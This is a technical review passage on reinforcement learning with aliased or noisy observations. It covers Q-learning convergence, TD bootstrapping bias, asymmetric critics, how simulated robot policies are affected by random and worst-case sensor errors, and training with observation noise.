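For example, suppose a sensor distinguishes a safe state, worth 10, from a dangerous one, worth −10, and is right 90% of the time. If the agent visits both equally often, the reading "dangerous" is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8. If the agent learns to visit the safe state ten times as often as the dangerous one, most "dangerous" readings become false alarms (10 × 0.1 = 1 for every 0.9 genuine ones). The same reading is then worth about +0.5, even though the sensor and the values of the two states haven't changed. In practice, a new policy usually changes the values of the states as well, so the learning target moves for both reasons.

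Singh and colleagues show that changing the policy can raise the value of one observation while lowering that of another, so there may be no policy that maximizes the value of every observation. This makes it hard to say which policy is best, so they recommend comparing policies by their average reward per step.

### The A/B example

In the following problem, the moving target prevents learning from ever settling. States A and B look identical. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action *b* gives 1 in B and 0 in A. After *a*, the next state is B with probability 0.9, and after *b*, it is A with probability 0.9. Singh and colleagues use a similar problem with deterministic transitions, in which the penalty for a wrong action is as large as the reward for a right one. By increasing both, they can make the loss from confusing just two states arbitrarily large.

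Suppose the agent plays *a* almost all the time. The state is then usually B, so *a* yields an average reward of about 0.1, while an occasional *b* yields about 0.9. The bootstrapped part of the target is the same for both actions because both lead to the same observation, so only these rewards affect the comparison. The higher estimate therefore goes to *b*, which becomes the greedy choice. Once the agent plays mostly *b*, however, the state is usually A, where *a* yields 0.9 and *b* yields 0.1, so the greedy choice switches back to *a*. Each set of estimates correctly ranks a single use of each action, but repeatedly following that ranking changes the usual state and reverses the ranking.

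| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0.1 |
| Coin toss at every step | 0.5 |
| Always the opposite of the last action | 0.9 |
| Best action with the state visible | 1 |

If the agent plays *a* with probability p at every step, its average reward is 0.1 + 1.6p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The agent can do better still by remembering its last action, because that action determines how likely each state is.

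The average reward of an agent that keeps switching actions depends on how often it switches. If it switches every n steps, it earns 0.9 on average in the first step after each switch and 0.1 in the others, for an overall average of 0.1 + 0.8/n per step. That is 0.9 if it switches every step, 0.5 if every second step, and 0.108 if every hundred steps.

### When Q-learning converges

Estimates can settle if the agent explores with a policy that never changes. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning on observations then converges with probability one, under three conditions. The exploration policy must keep trying every action, the hidden states must settle into a long-run distribution that does not depend on where they started, and the learning rates must shrink in the usual way without ever increasing. The limit satisfies

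Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s, a) max Q(o′, a′) ]

This is the usual equation for Q-values with the hidden states averaged out. The weights P(s | o, a) depend on the exploration policy, so different ways of exploring can lead to different Q-values. In an MDP, as Sinha and Mahajan point out, the Q-values converge to the same limit under every policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

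Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. If an agent explores the A/B problem by playing *a* 60% of the time, the state is A with probability 0.42, so the average immediate rewards are 0.42 for *a* and 0.58 for *b*. The agent learns to play *b* every time, which earns 0.1 per step, compared with 0.48 for the exploration policy.

The convergence result of Kara and Yüksel for finite windows likewise requires fixed exploration and a hidden process that settles down. The limit is the exact solution of an approximate belief model. Sinha and Mahajan give a version for any summary of the history that the agent can update step by step. The learned policy's loss, compared with the best policy that uses the full history, is at most

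(2 ÷ (1 − γ)) × (e + γ d ρ)

where e measures the error in predicting the next reward from the summary, d measures the error in predicting the next summary, and ρ reflects how much the learned values vary.

In the A/B problem, coin-toss exploration gives an average reward of 0.5 for each action. Given the last action, the true averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so e is 0.4. The next observation is always the same, so d is 0. The bound is therefore 0.8 ÷ (1 − γ), equivalent to 0.8 per step, which is exactly the gap between the best policy with memory and a fixed action. If the summary includes the last action, both errors and the bound are zero.

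Most agents adjust their policy while they learn. A common rule is to take the greedy action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Perkins and Precup explain in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* why adjusting the policy this way can prevent convergence. A tiny change in the value estimates can switch the greedy action and so change how often the agent visits each state, which can then change the estimates by a large amount.

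Smoother rules avoid the sudden switch. In *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, Perkins and Pendrith (2002) proved that a fixed point exists whenever the action probabilities vary continuously with the estimates, but they did not prove that either algorithm reaches one. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, not the best one. Perkins and Precup later proved convergence for a method that repeatedly evaluates a policy with Sarsa until the estimates settle, then updates the policy. It reaches the same policy from any start if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy changes gradually enough as the estimates change. How gradual this change must be depends on the environment, and the result does not guarantee the quality of the final policy.

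The A/B problem illustrates both results. Under the softmax rule, the probability of playing *a* is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[Q(a) − Q(b)] ÷ T))

where a higher temperature T makes the policy less sensitive to the estimates. Since Q(a) − Q(b) = 0.8 − 1.6p, the coin toss is a fixed point at every temperature. But an agent that alternates between full evaluation and updating is sure to approach it only if T is above 0.4. At T = 0.1, an agent that starts with p = 0.6 moves to 0.17, then to 0.995, then to 0.0004, and keeps alternating between the two extremes.

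*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the kind of fixed point Perkins and Pendrith found can earn much less than an oscillating policy. In the A/B problem, the coin toss earns 0.5, while switching at every step earns 0.9.

The circularity disappears if the hidden part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions, as weather does for a delivery robot. According to *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri et al., 2026), conventional algorithms can then converge to the solution of an MDP averaged over the hidden conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If the agent's actions do affect the hidden part, the decision problem inferred from the observations changes whenever the policy does.

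The Q-learning guarantees above also assume a table with a separate entry for each observation or window. Fewer guarantees hold when the agent approximates its Q-values with a function. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the training policy ignores the current estimates. The equation for the limit then has either no solution or several, and the algorithm is unstable in both cases. In another example, the equation has two solutions under the greedy policy even though the approximation can represent the true Q-function exactly. These problems can occur without corrupted observations, so an experiment that finds diverging Q-values under noise needs a clean run for comparison.

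### Bias from bootstrapping

Bootstrapping adds its own error. Singh and colleagues prove that even when the policy is fixed, TD learning with one-step targets generally doesn't converge to the average value V(o) defined above. They give an example from Richard Sutton in which two routes start from distinct observations and then pass through different states that look the same to the agent. The first route then yields a reward of 2 and the second yields none. If the agent takes both routes equally often, the shared observation has an average value of 1. Without discounting, one-step TD passes this value back to both starting observations, although their correct values are 2 and 0.

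More data doesn't correct this error, because the estimate of 1 is already the exact average for the shared observation. Monte Carlo evaluation, which averages complete returns instead of bootstrapping, gets both values right. Many algorithms use a parameter λ to set a compromise between the two methods. At λ = 0, the target contains one actual reward followed by an estimate, and as λ approaches 1, more actual rewards come before the estimate. With an intermediate λ, the first route would be valued above the second, but both values would still be wrong.

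The error can also spoil decisions in states the agent observes perfectly. Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, describes a problem in which the agent makes only one decision, at the start, between a long route and a short one. The long route gives a reward of 1 after two further steps, and the short route gives a reward of −1 after one. The final states of the two routes look alike. With γ = 0.9, the true returns are 0.81 and −0.9, so the agent should choose the long route.

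Suppose the agent takes the long route 90% of the time. The shared final observation is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Discounting this over the two routes gives 0.65 for the long one and 0.72 for the short one, so the agent switches. When it takes the short route 90% of the time, the final observation is worth −0.8 and the estimates become −0.65 for the long route and −0.72 for the short one, so the agent switches back. Neither Q-learning nor Sarsa can settle on either route, although Monte Carlo evaluation would quickly find the right one.

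Longer lookahead doesn't prevent every oscillation. In a second problem from Perkins, the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice, with the same observation each time. For example, the total reward could be 0 for choosing 0 twice, 1 for choosing 1 twice, and 2 for choosing one of each. Whichever action the agent usually chooses, the other looks better, because choosing it occasionally produces a mixed sequence. Perkins proves that if the agent explores only a little, Sarsa cannot converge in problems of this kind for any value of λ. Instead, it oscillates between the best and the worst fixed action.

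Perkins proposes valuing an action at an observation by the return the agent gets when it takes that action every time the observation appears. With values defined this way, a policy is stable only if no change of action at a single observation would improve it. In the A/B problem, both actions would then have the same value, so the agent would have no reason to switch, but it would still earn only 0.1 per step.

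Perkins tested the method in a maze of 11 squares, where the agent could observe only whether the squares to its left and right were open. All 100 memoryless runs settled on the same policy, worth 0.24, within 4,551 episodes. When the agent could also use its previous observation, 75 of 100 runs reached a policy worth 0.62, but the last run to settle needed about 3.6 million episodes.

### Variance, flattened slopes and overestimation

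Aliasing also makes the TD targets more variable. In the A/B problem, the reward is certain if the state is visible. If the state is hidden and the agent tosses a coin, the reward for action *a* is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Amiri and colleagues describe this extra variance as irreducible, because the observation lacks the information to account for it, however much data the agent collects.

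The error that noise causes in the average shrinks with more data, as long as the policy stays fixed and the learning rate falls. With a constant learning rate α and independent targets, the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation √(α ÷ (2 − α)) times that of the targets. For α = 0.1 and a target standard deviation of 0.5, this is about 0.11. When two actions have similar values, fluctuations of this size can determine which one looks better.

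Noise in the inputs has a different effect: it flattens the relationship between a reading and its value. Suppose the value of position x is k × x, positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the sensor adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The line that best predicts value from the noisy reading has the slope

k × 10² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.8k

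Statisticians call this attenuation. Noise is often part of the reason a reading is far from the centre, so the true position tends to be closer to the centre than the reading. The flatter slope is therefore correct for an agent that will keep using the noisy sensor, but it will be 20% too flat if the agent later gets a clean one. More data only makes the estimate of 0.8k more precise, whereas averaging four readings of each position would raise the slope to 0.94k.

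One-step TD can flatten the slope much further. Suppose the reward at each step equals x, and x shrinks on average by a constant factor per step which, multiplied by γ, gives 0.9. The true value of x is then x ÷ (1 − 0.9), a slope of 10, and the best slope for noisy readings is 8. One-step TD uses the noisy reading to predict the immediate reward, with a slope of 0.8, and also to predict the next reading, which makes x appear to fade faster than it really does. The learned slope is

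0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.9

The drop from 10 to 8 is the right adjustment to a noisy sensor, while the further drop to 2.9 is a learning error. Using complete returns would remove this error, but collecting more data with the same one-step target would not.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one that is too high by chance. If two actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56σ on average. With ten such actions, the average excess is 1.54σ. Bootstrapping can compound this error. If taking the maximum adds an excess c at every step and nothing corrects it, the bias in the Q-values grows to γc ÷ (1 − γ), or 9c for γ = 0.9. Noisier observations can increase the overestimate by making the targets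 more variable.

With tabular Q-values, fixed exploration and falling learning rates, more data removes this overestimation because the random errors vanish, but it doesn't remove overestimation caused by aliasing. If an agent explores the A/B problem by playing *a* nearly all the time, its Q-value for *b* converges to about 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 for γ = 0.9, as if *b* could give a reward of 0.9 at every step. An agent that switched permanently to *b* would receive about 0.9 once and 0.1 per step afterwards, for a discounted return of 1.8.

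### When learning costs more than lack of memory

Gözel calculates how much aliasing bias can raise the cost in the control problem described earlier. In that problem, a hidden quantity z disturbs v, which should stay near zero, and lack of memory alone adds only 10.4% to the cost. The best memoryless controller applies a force of −1.649 × v, and the multiplier 1.649 is its gain.

The learner in Gözel's analysis is an actor-critic, in which the critic estimates values and the actor uses those estimates to adjust the policy. The critic fits a quadratic function of v with one-step TD. The true value functions are also quadratic, so any error comes from what the critic observes, not from the type of function it fits.

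At the best gain, the critic's fitted function has a curvature of 16.7, compared with a true value of 1.11. Gözel derives the formula

curvature = h (q + r k²) m² ÷ (m² − β x²)

where h is the time step, k the gain, m the average of v², x the average product of successive readings, and β the discount per step. The constants q and r set the cost of deviations and of control force. Successive readings are nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.996, so the denominator is close to zero and the curvature is large.

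One-step TD treats this correlation as if it compounded from step to step, which would make a deviation in v last for more than 200 steps. But the hidden push fades after about 20 steps, and the controller brings v back. As a result, the critic greatly overestimates the penalty for large deviations, so the actor raises the gain. This error is the opposite of the flattening that sensor noise causes, because the hidden variable makes successive readings too similar instead of too different.

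The actor's expected update reaches zero only at a gain of 24.79, fifteen times the best value, where the cost is 35% above that of the best memoryless controller. At that gain, the controller cancels the hidden push almost completely and keeps v very close to zero, but it uses far more control force than this benefit justifies. Gözel also started six simulated learners at the best gain. All six moved away from it, reaching a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

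To check that aliasing was responsible, Gözel considered a critic that receives the full state while the actor still receives only v. The expected update then follows the true gradient and is zero at the best gain, 1.649. The policy class and the discounting are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Longer lookahead also fixes the problem, but only when λ is high enough. The excess cost remains near a third up to λ = 0.95 and falls to 1.5% at λ = 0.99. The λ at which it drops depends on how long the hidden quantity persists. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% with the default settings but 3.9% if the hidden quantity fades twice as fast.

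Gözel then trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, for 10 million steps. Some networks received only the latest reading and others the last 32, which contain enough information to estimate z. The table gives the predicted cost and the median over five runs. For comparison, the best memoryless controller has a cost of 0.2196.

| λ | Predicted cost | PPO, latest reading | PPO, last 32 readings |
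|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Increasing λ had a much larger effect than access to past readings, which made little difference. Gözel had also predicted that keeping the amount of exploration constant would prevent the failure at λ = 0.9, but none of the five runs kept the good policy.

In this problem, learning therefore causes a larger loss than the restriction to memoryless policies when the lookahead is short. At λ = 0.99, the predicted loss from learning is smaller than the 10.4% loss from having no memory. The balance can also differ in other problems. In the A/B problem the two losses are equal, because having no memory lowers the best average reward from 0.9 to 0.5, and learning a fixed action instead of a coin toss lowers the average by another 0.4.

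The formulas describe only the average update, and Gözel does not prove that actual runs converge to the predicted gain. In several runs with fixed exploration, the gain rose and then collapsed towards zero, which the theory doesn't explain. The finding about past readings is also tentative, because agents given past readings did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 in an earlier implementation with shorter training. Gözel has not identified the reason for the difference, and has not tested recurrent networks, which learn what to remember.

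### Critics with access to the true state

Giving the critic the true state is practical when training takes place in a simulator, because the simulator provides the state and the agent doesn't need the critic after training. In this arrangement, called asymmetric actor-critic, the actor still learns to act on observations alone. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares error bounds for critics with and without the state, using linear approximations. Only the bound for the critic without the state includes terms caused by aliasing. According to Sinha and Mahajan, an actor trained with such a critic follows the gradient of the return predicted by the aliased estimates, which can differ from the gradient of the actual return.

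If the policy has memory, the critic needs more than the state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that critics that receive only the state, a common type, can bias learning. In the two-door problem, suppose the prize is on the left and the agent opens whichever door its single reading indicates, with the same payoffs as before. The agent gains 1 after a correct reading and loses 3 after a wrong one, but the state is the same in both cases, so the critic must use the average of 0.2 for both. The critic also can't credit the agent for taking a second reading, because a reading doesn't change the state.

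Baisero and Amato solve this by giving the critic both the state and the agent's history. In their experiments, this critic led to better policies, faster learning or both than critics given only the history or only the state. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the state and the policy's own memory are enough to avoid bias, even if that memory omits part of the history. In simulated pursuits, this version learned faster and performed better than one with the full history. Its advantage over a state-only critic was slight in an arena with walls, where the pursuer's history matters most.

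A better critic does not give the policy more information to act on. In the A/B problem, a critic with the true state can guide a memoryless policy to the coin toss, which earns 0.5. Reaching 0.9 requires a policy that remembers its last action, and reaching 1 requires seeing the state when acting. The method also doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning, where the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values. If those values depended on the true state, the agent would need the state after training too. If the training data comes only from the faulty sensors, the true state may not be available even to the critic.

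## Experiments that corrupt observations only after training

When experimenters train a policy on clean observations, freeze it and then corrupt its observations, any drop in performance reflects how the finished policy handles the corruption, not how corruption affects training. Most of these experiments use simulated robots, which let experimenters control the error exactly.

### Five kinds of error in cart-pole

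Glossop and colleagues trained four algorithms on cart-pole without added disturbances. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard actor-critic methods, while the other two are designed for robustness. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the agent against an opponent that applies destabilising forces, and RAP uses a population of such opponents. Starting states varied during training, but every test began from the same state. Each result is an average over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps.

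The reward at each step was exp(−J), where J is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the goal state and the squared control effort. An agent earns 1 per step if it holds the pole upright at the centre without using any force, and its reward approaches 0 as it strays. The table shows how errors in the observations affected the average reward per step.

| Error | Timing | Effect on the four policies |
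|---|---|---|
| White noise | A new random value at every step | Little harm |
| Impulse | Lasts two steps, near the start | No significant effect, even at very large sizes |
| Step | Starts at the same time and stays | A large drop, even at small sizes |
| Sawtooth wave | Climbs, drops back at once, repeats | Reward quickly falls to zero |
| Triangle wave | Climbs and descends at the same rate, repeats | Reward falls to zero at even smaller sizes |

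The impulse and the step are the easiest to compare because they start at the same moment and differ only in how long they last. White noise is harder to compare with the others because its size is measured as a standard deviation and theirs as a height.

The choice of algorithm mattered less than the shape of the error. PPO performed best under strong white noise and under step errors overall, while SAC did slightly better on small steps but failed quickly as they grew. RARL and RAP had no consistent advantage, perhaps because their training opponents disturbed forces, not sensors.

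Impulses that Glossop and colleagues applied to the agent's actions or directly to the pole did much more damage than impulses in the agent's observations. A real push moves the pole, whereas a false reading does harm only through the actions it triggers. The agent can usually recover from those actions once the readings are correct again.

### Why independent errors average out

Glossop and colleagues suggest that a step error may force the system to adapt to a new baseline, while an impulse soon passes. A simple controller shows the difference numerically. Suppose that at each step a cart moves a tenth of the way towards the place where its sensor puts the centre. If x is its true position and e is the sensor error, then

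next x = x − 0.1 × (x + e) = 0.9x − 0.1e

Each error displaces the cart by a tenth of its size, and this displacement then shrinks by 10% per step. Independent errors point in different directions and partly cancel. If their standard deviation is σ, the cart's position fluctuates with a standard deviation of

σ × √(0.1² ÷ (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.23σ

A constant error never cancels, and the cart comes to rest only where x = −e. Errors of 5 cm therefore have very different effects:

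| Sensor error | Resulting error in position |
|---|---|
| Independent noise, standard deviation 5 cm | Standard deviation 1.1 cm |
| 5 cm for two steps | At most 0.95 cm, then fading |
| Constant 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Sine wave of height 5 cm, repeating every 10 steps | Wave of height 0.8 cm |
| Sine wave of height 5 cm, repeating every 100 steps | Wave of height 4.3 cm |

A periodic error is harmful if it changes slowly compared with the controller, which here takes about ten steps to respond. The cart then has time to follow the false reading before the error reverses.

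In cart-pole, a constant sensor error can move the cart far from the centre. Suppose the controller sets its force from a weighted sum of the readings, in which one radian of lean counts as much as 20 metres of displacement. If the angle sensor is off by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, an upright pole appears to lean. The system can come to rest only where the position reading cancels this false lean, which is 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre from the centre. A slightly larger error could require a position beyond the end of the track, or one the policy never encountered in training. This may be why performance collapsed abruptly once the step error passed a certain size.

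### Larger losses in walking and running

Averaging protects an agent only if it can recover from each bad action. A walking robot has fewer chances to recover, because one badly placed foot can end the episode. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained 12 PPO policies on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and tested each in 20 episodes. The average return was 3,724 with clean observations. Independent Gaussian noise reduced it by 32%, to 2,522, at a standard deviation of 0.2 and by 75%, to 938, at 0.4.

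In another test, Zhao and colleagues varied physical properties, such as the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, either at every step or once per episode. How long each change lasted made little difference. At the larger of two settings, the average return was 2,529 when the properties changed at every step and 2,462 when they changed once per episode. They did not test constant sensor offsets in this way, so the result doesn't contradict the cart-pole findings.

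Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which an experimenter can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, during training or only afterwards. One experiment trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and then added Gaussian noise in testing. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the losses relative to the clean return of 5,751:

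| Standard deviation | Return, noisy observations | Return, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 901 (84.3% loss) | 3,790 (34.1% loss) |
| 0.15 | 616 (89.3% loss) | 3,072 (46.6% loss) |

Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations don't necessarily represent equally strong changes. Noise of 0.1 is about 6 degrees for a joint angle in radians, but minor for the velocity of a joint that turns at several radians per second. In an action, it may be a small or large fraction of the available force. The table therefore doesn't show that observation noise is inherently worse than action noise. On Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues found that action noise was worse at a standard deviation of 0.2, with a 43% loss compared with 32% from observation noise.

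The policy had already lost most of its return at 0.10, so the small increase in loss between 0.10 and 0.15 doesn't mean that it tolerates the additional noise well.

The taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues classifies such tests by what changes and when. It splits the probability of everything that happens in one step into five factors:

p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

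The distributions of the initial state, observation, action, next state and reward can change between training and testing, during continued interaction, or both. Adding sensor noise after clean training changes only the observation distribution, p(o | s), between training and testing. Action noise instead counts as a change in the next-state distribution, p(s′ | s, a), in line with Bordne and Biedenkapp's averaged transition probabilities.

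A change in where an agent starts and a change in its observations can hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the fault can't be detected from how often it sees each side. It may become detectable only once the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

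### Which clean-trained policies cope better

A policy that scores well in training may be fragile. Zhao and colleagues compared the training return of seven PPO variants with their total test return over a range of noise levels. With observation noise, the correlation was −0.95 on HalfCheetah and −0.76 on Walker2d, but between −0.20 and −0.03 on three other tasks. Seven variants are a small sample, but robustness also changed within individual training runs on Walker2d, first improving and then declining as training continued. Smaller networks often generalised better, although no variant was best on every task.

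One possible remedy is to make the policy react less to small variations in its readings. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for predictable behaviour to SAC. The reward is based on total correlation, which measures how much shorter a description of an episode becomes when it encodes all the steps together instead of separately. A regular gait has a high total correlation because each stride helps to predict the next.

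They tested the policies on eight control tasks with Gaussian observation noise between 0.02 and 0.1, using 20 training runs per task. Their method had the highest average score at each noise level. This doesn't establish that its policies were less sensitive to noise, because they also scored higher on several tasks without noise. On Hopper Stand, for example, the clean scores were 933 for their method and 683 for SAC. Walker Stand provides better evidence, because the clean scores were almost equal, at 983 and 985, and their method's more predictable policy still did better under noise. On Cheetah Run, the two methods were comparable under noise.

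### Random and worst-case errors

Random noise shows what errors of a given size do on average, but some errors of that size can be far more damaging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP to describe the worst case. For each state s, it specifies a set B(s) of permitted readings. An adversary chooses one of these readings, and the policy acts on it, while the environment continues from the true state. In the robot experiments, each reading can be wrong by at most ε:

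B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i }

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

This is the ordinary equation for a policy's value, except that the policy acts on the most harmful permitted reading. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same framework. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lets the adversary draw readings from a distribution that depends on the state, so ordinary sensor noise is a special case. If noise never exceeds ε, the policy's expected return under that noise can't be lower than its worst-case value.

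Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, measured the gap for PPO policies trained on clean observations. The random errors were uniformly distributed, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes. The last column gives the lowest return from six kinds of perturbation, so the true worst case could be lower.

| Robot | Number of readings | ε | Clean return | Random errors | Worst found |
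|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |

A negative return means the robot did worse than standing still. In the HalfCheetah and Ant tests, the false readings made it move in the wrong direction.

Worst-case errors are so much more harmful partly because they don't cancel over time. In the cart example, a constant error displaces the cart by 5 cm, while errors drawn uniformly at random between −5 cm and 5 cm give its position a standard deviation of only 0.7 cm.

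Worst-case errors can also add up across sensors. Suppose an action depends equally on n readings. The worst total error is nε, while independent uniform errors have a total with a standard deviation of ε√(n/3). The worst total is therefore √(3n) times that standard deviation, or about 7 times for 17 readings and 18 times for 111. This fits the result for Ant, which has the most readings and had the smallest percentage loss from random errors but the largest from worst-case ones. Other differences between the robots could also explain it.

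Even results for random noise are hard to compare across experiments. On HalfCheetah, the table shows a 23% loss at ε = 0.15, whereas Gu and colleagues recorded an 89% loss at a standard deviation of 0.15. In the first case, ε limits the error in normalised readings, and uniform errors within that limit have a standard deviation of only 0.087. The policies also differed. A noise level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise's distribution and units and any rescaling of the readings.

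Zhang and colleagues (2020) also bound the worst-case loss by how strongly the policy reacts to errors. Let D be the greatest distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted reading of it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, then

loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 19,800 × R_max × D. Returns can't differ by more than 200 × R_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. Like the sensor-failure bound of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, it is more useful for showing why smooth policies are safer than for predicting actual losses.

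Making a policy smoother can reduce its clean return. Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a training penalty for changing the action in response to permitted observation errors. In the 2021 tests, a HalfCheetah policy trained this way kept 83% of its return in the worst case found, but its clean return was 3,632, about half that of ordinary PPO. On Walker2d, the penalty did not affect the clean return and raised the worst return from 1,086 to 2,908.

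### Lost information or an unsuitable policy

A large worst-case loss doesn't prove that the readings contain too little information. Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent stores its policy in a table, so there are no neural-network errors. It reaches the goal easily when it sees its true position, but an adversary that can report any neighbouring square as the agent's position can make the agent enter a trap repeatedly.

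For a fixed adversary, the agent faces a POMDP whose observation function is ν(ŝ | s), the probability of reporting ŝ in state s. Zhang and colleagues solved this POMDP with a policy that has eight memory states and almost eliminated the loss. The readings therefore contained enough information to avoid most of the loss, but the original policy treated them as true positions. A different adversary could still defeat the new policy.

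Adding memory doesn't always make a policy more robust to corrupted observations. Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO policies with a recurrent network on clean observations. The recurrent policies' worst returns were slightly higher than those of memoryless policies on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but lower on HalfCheetah (−886 compared with −660). One likely reason is that these simulators give the agent nearly all the information it needs at each step, so a policy trained on clean observations gains little from learning to check a reading against earlier ones. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that a policy designed to use history could get higher returns than any memoryless one by detecting patterns in the false readings.

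### Image observations

An error too small for a person to notice can make a policy that acts on images fail. Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested deep Q-networks on Atari games and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Harmful changes of this size lowered the average score in Pong from 21, the best possible result, to −21, the worst. The average fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

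A moved camera causes a different kind of error, which lasts the whole episode. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed tests from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, in which policies controlled a simulated hand after the camera had been moved from its training position. The success rate of one method, PIE-G, fell from about 86% to 71% with a mild change of view and to 16% with a severe one. The success rate of another, SGQN, fell from about 89% to 73% with the mild change and to 51% with the severe one. The starting figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves.

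The same tests show that robustness to one visual change is a poor predictor of robustness to another. A third method, VRL3, succeeded about 90% of the time in the original scene and 61% with the mild camera change, but it failed completely after a mild change of colours. The taxonomy classes new colours as a change to the scene and a new camera position as a change to the observation, although the policy receives both as changed pixels.

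Limits on how much each pixel can change don't cover most camera movements. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which measures returns with and without a test-time adversary, explicitly excludes changes to image content that exceed the paper's limit, ε. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by far more than 1/255, so a policy that withstands every permitted pixel error may still fail when someone bumps the camera.

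## Experiments that add observation noise during training

Noise during training affects the data an agent learns from as well as the actions it takes. Glossop and colleagues found that cart-pole agents trained with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it, even in tests with noise. This may be surprising if the errors average zero, because one might expect them to cancel once the agent has collected enough data. Bordne and Biedenkapp investigated what goes wrong in such training.

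Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. A two-legged robot has to run in walker-run, a four-legged one has to run in quadruped-run, and a human-like figure has to walk in humanoid-walk. The last two tasks are harder. The agents receive numerical readings from the robot's body, not images. To add noise, the researchers adopted a method from *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019), a testbed for studying what makes reinforcement-learning problems hard. Software between the agent and the simulator adds a fresh Gaussian error to every reading or every action at each step, while the simulated physics stays the same.

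### Why noise might not average out

Errors cancel only if all samples count about equally. SAC stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of it, which gives early samples more weight. Suppose the buffer never discards anything, and the agent draws 256 stored steps at random after each new step. By step N, it has drawn step i about 256 × ln(N/i) times. After a million steps, it has drawn step 10,000 about 1,180 times and step 500,000 about 177 times.

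This imbalance matters mainly if the network cannot later revise what it has learned. Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets, and Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that a network with little plasticity left stays biased towards its noisy early samples. If so, methods that preserve plasticity should help more as the noise grows.

*Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, describes re-initialising parts of the network as the most direct remedy and normalisation as another effective one. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested both, separately and together, against ordinary SAC:

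- With periodic resets, the agent replaces the weights of its actor and critics with fresh random ones every 200,000 steps, but keeps its stored experience. Resets also even out the sampling. After a reset at step 800,000, the new networks draw each older sample about 57 times by the end of the run, whether it comes from step 10,000 or step 500,000.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer of the network to a standard average and spread, which keeps them from growing too large.

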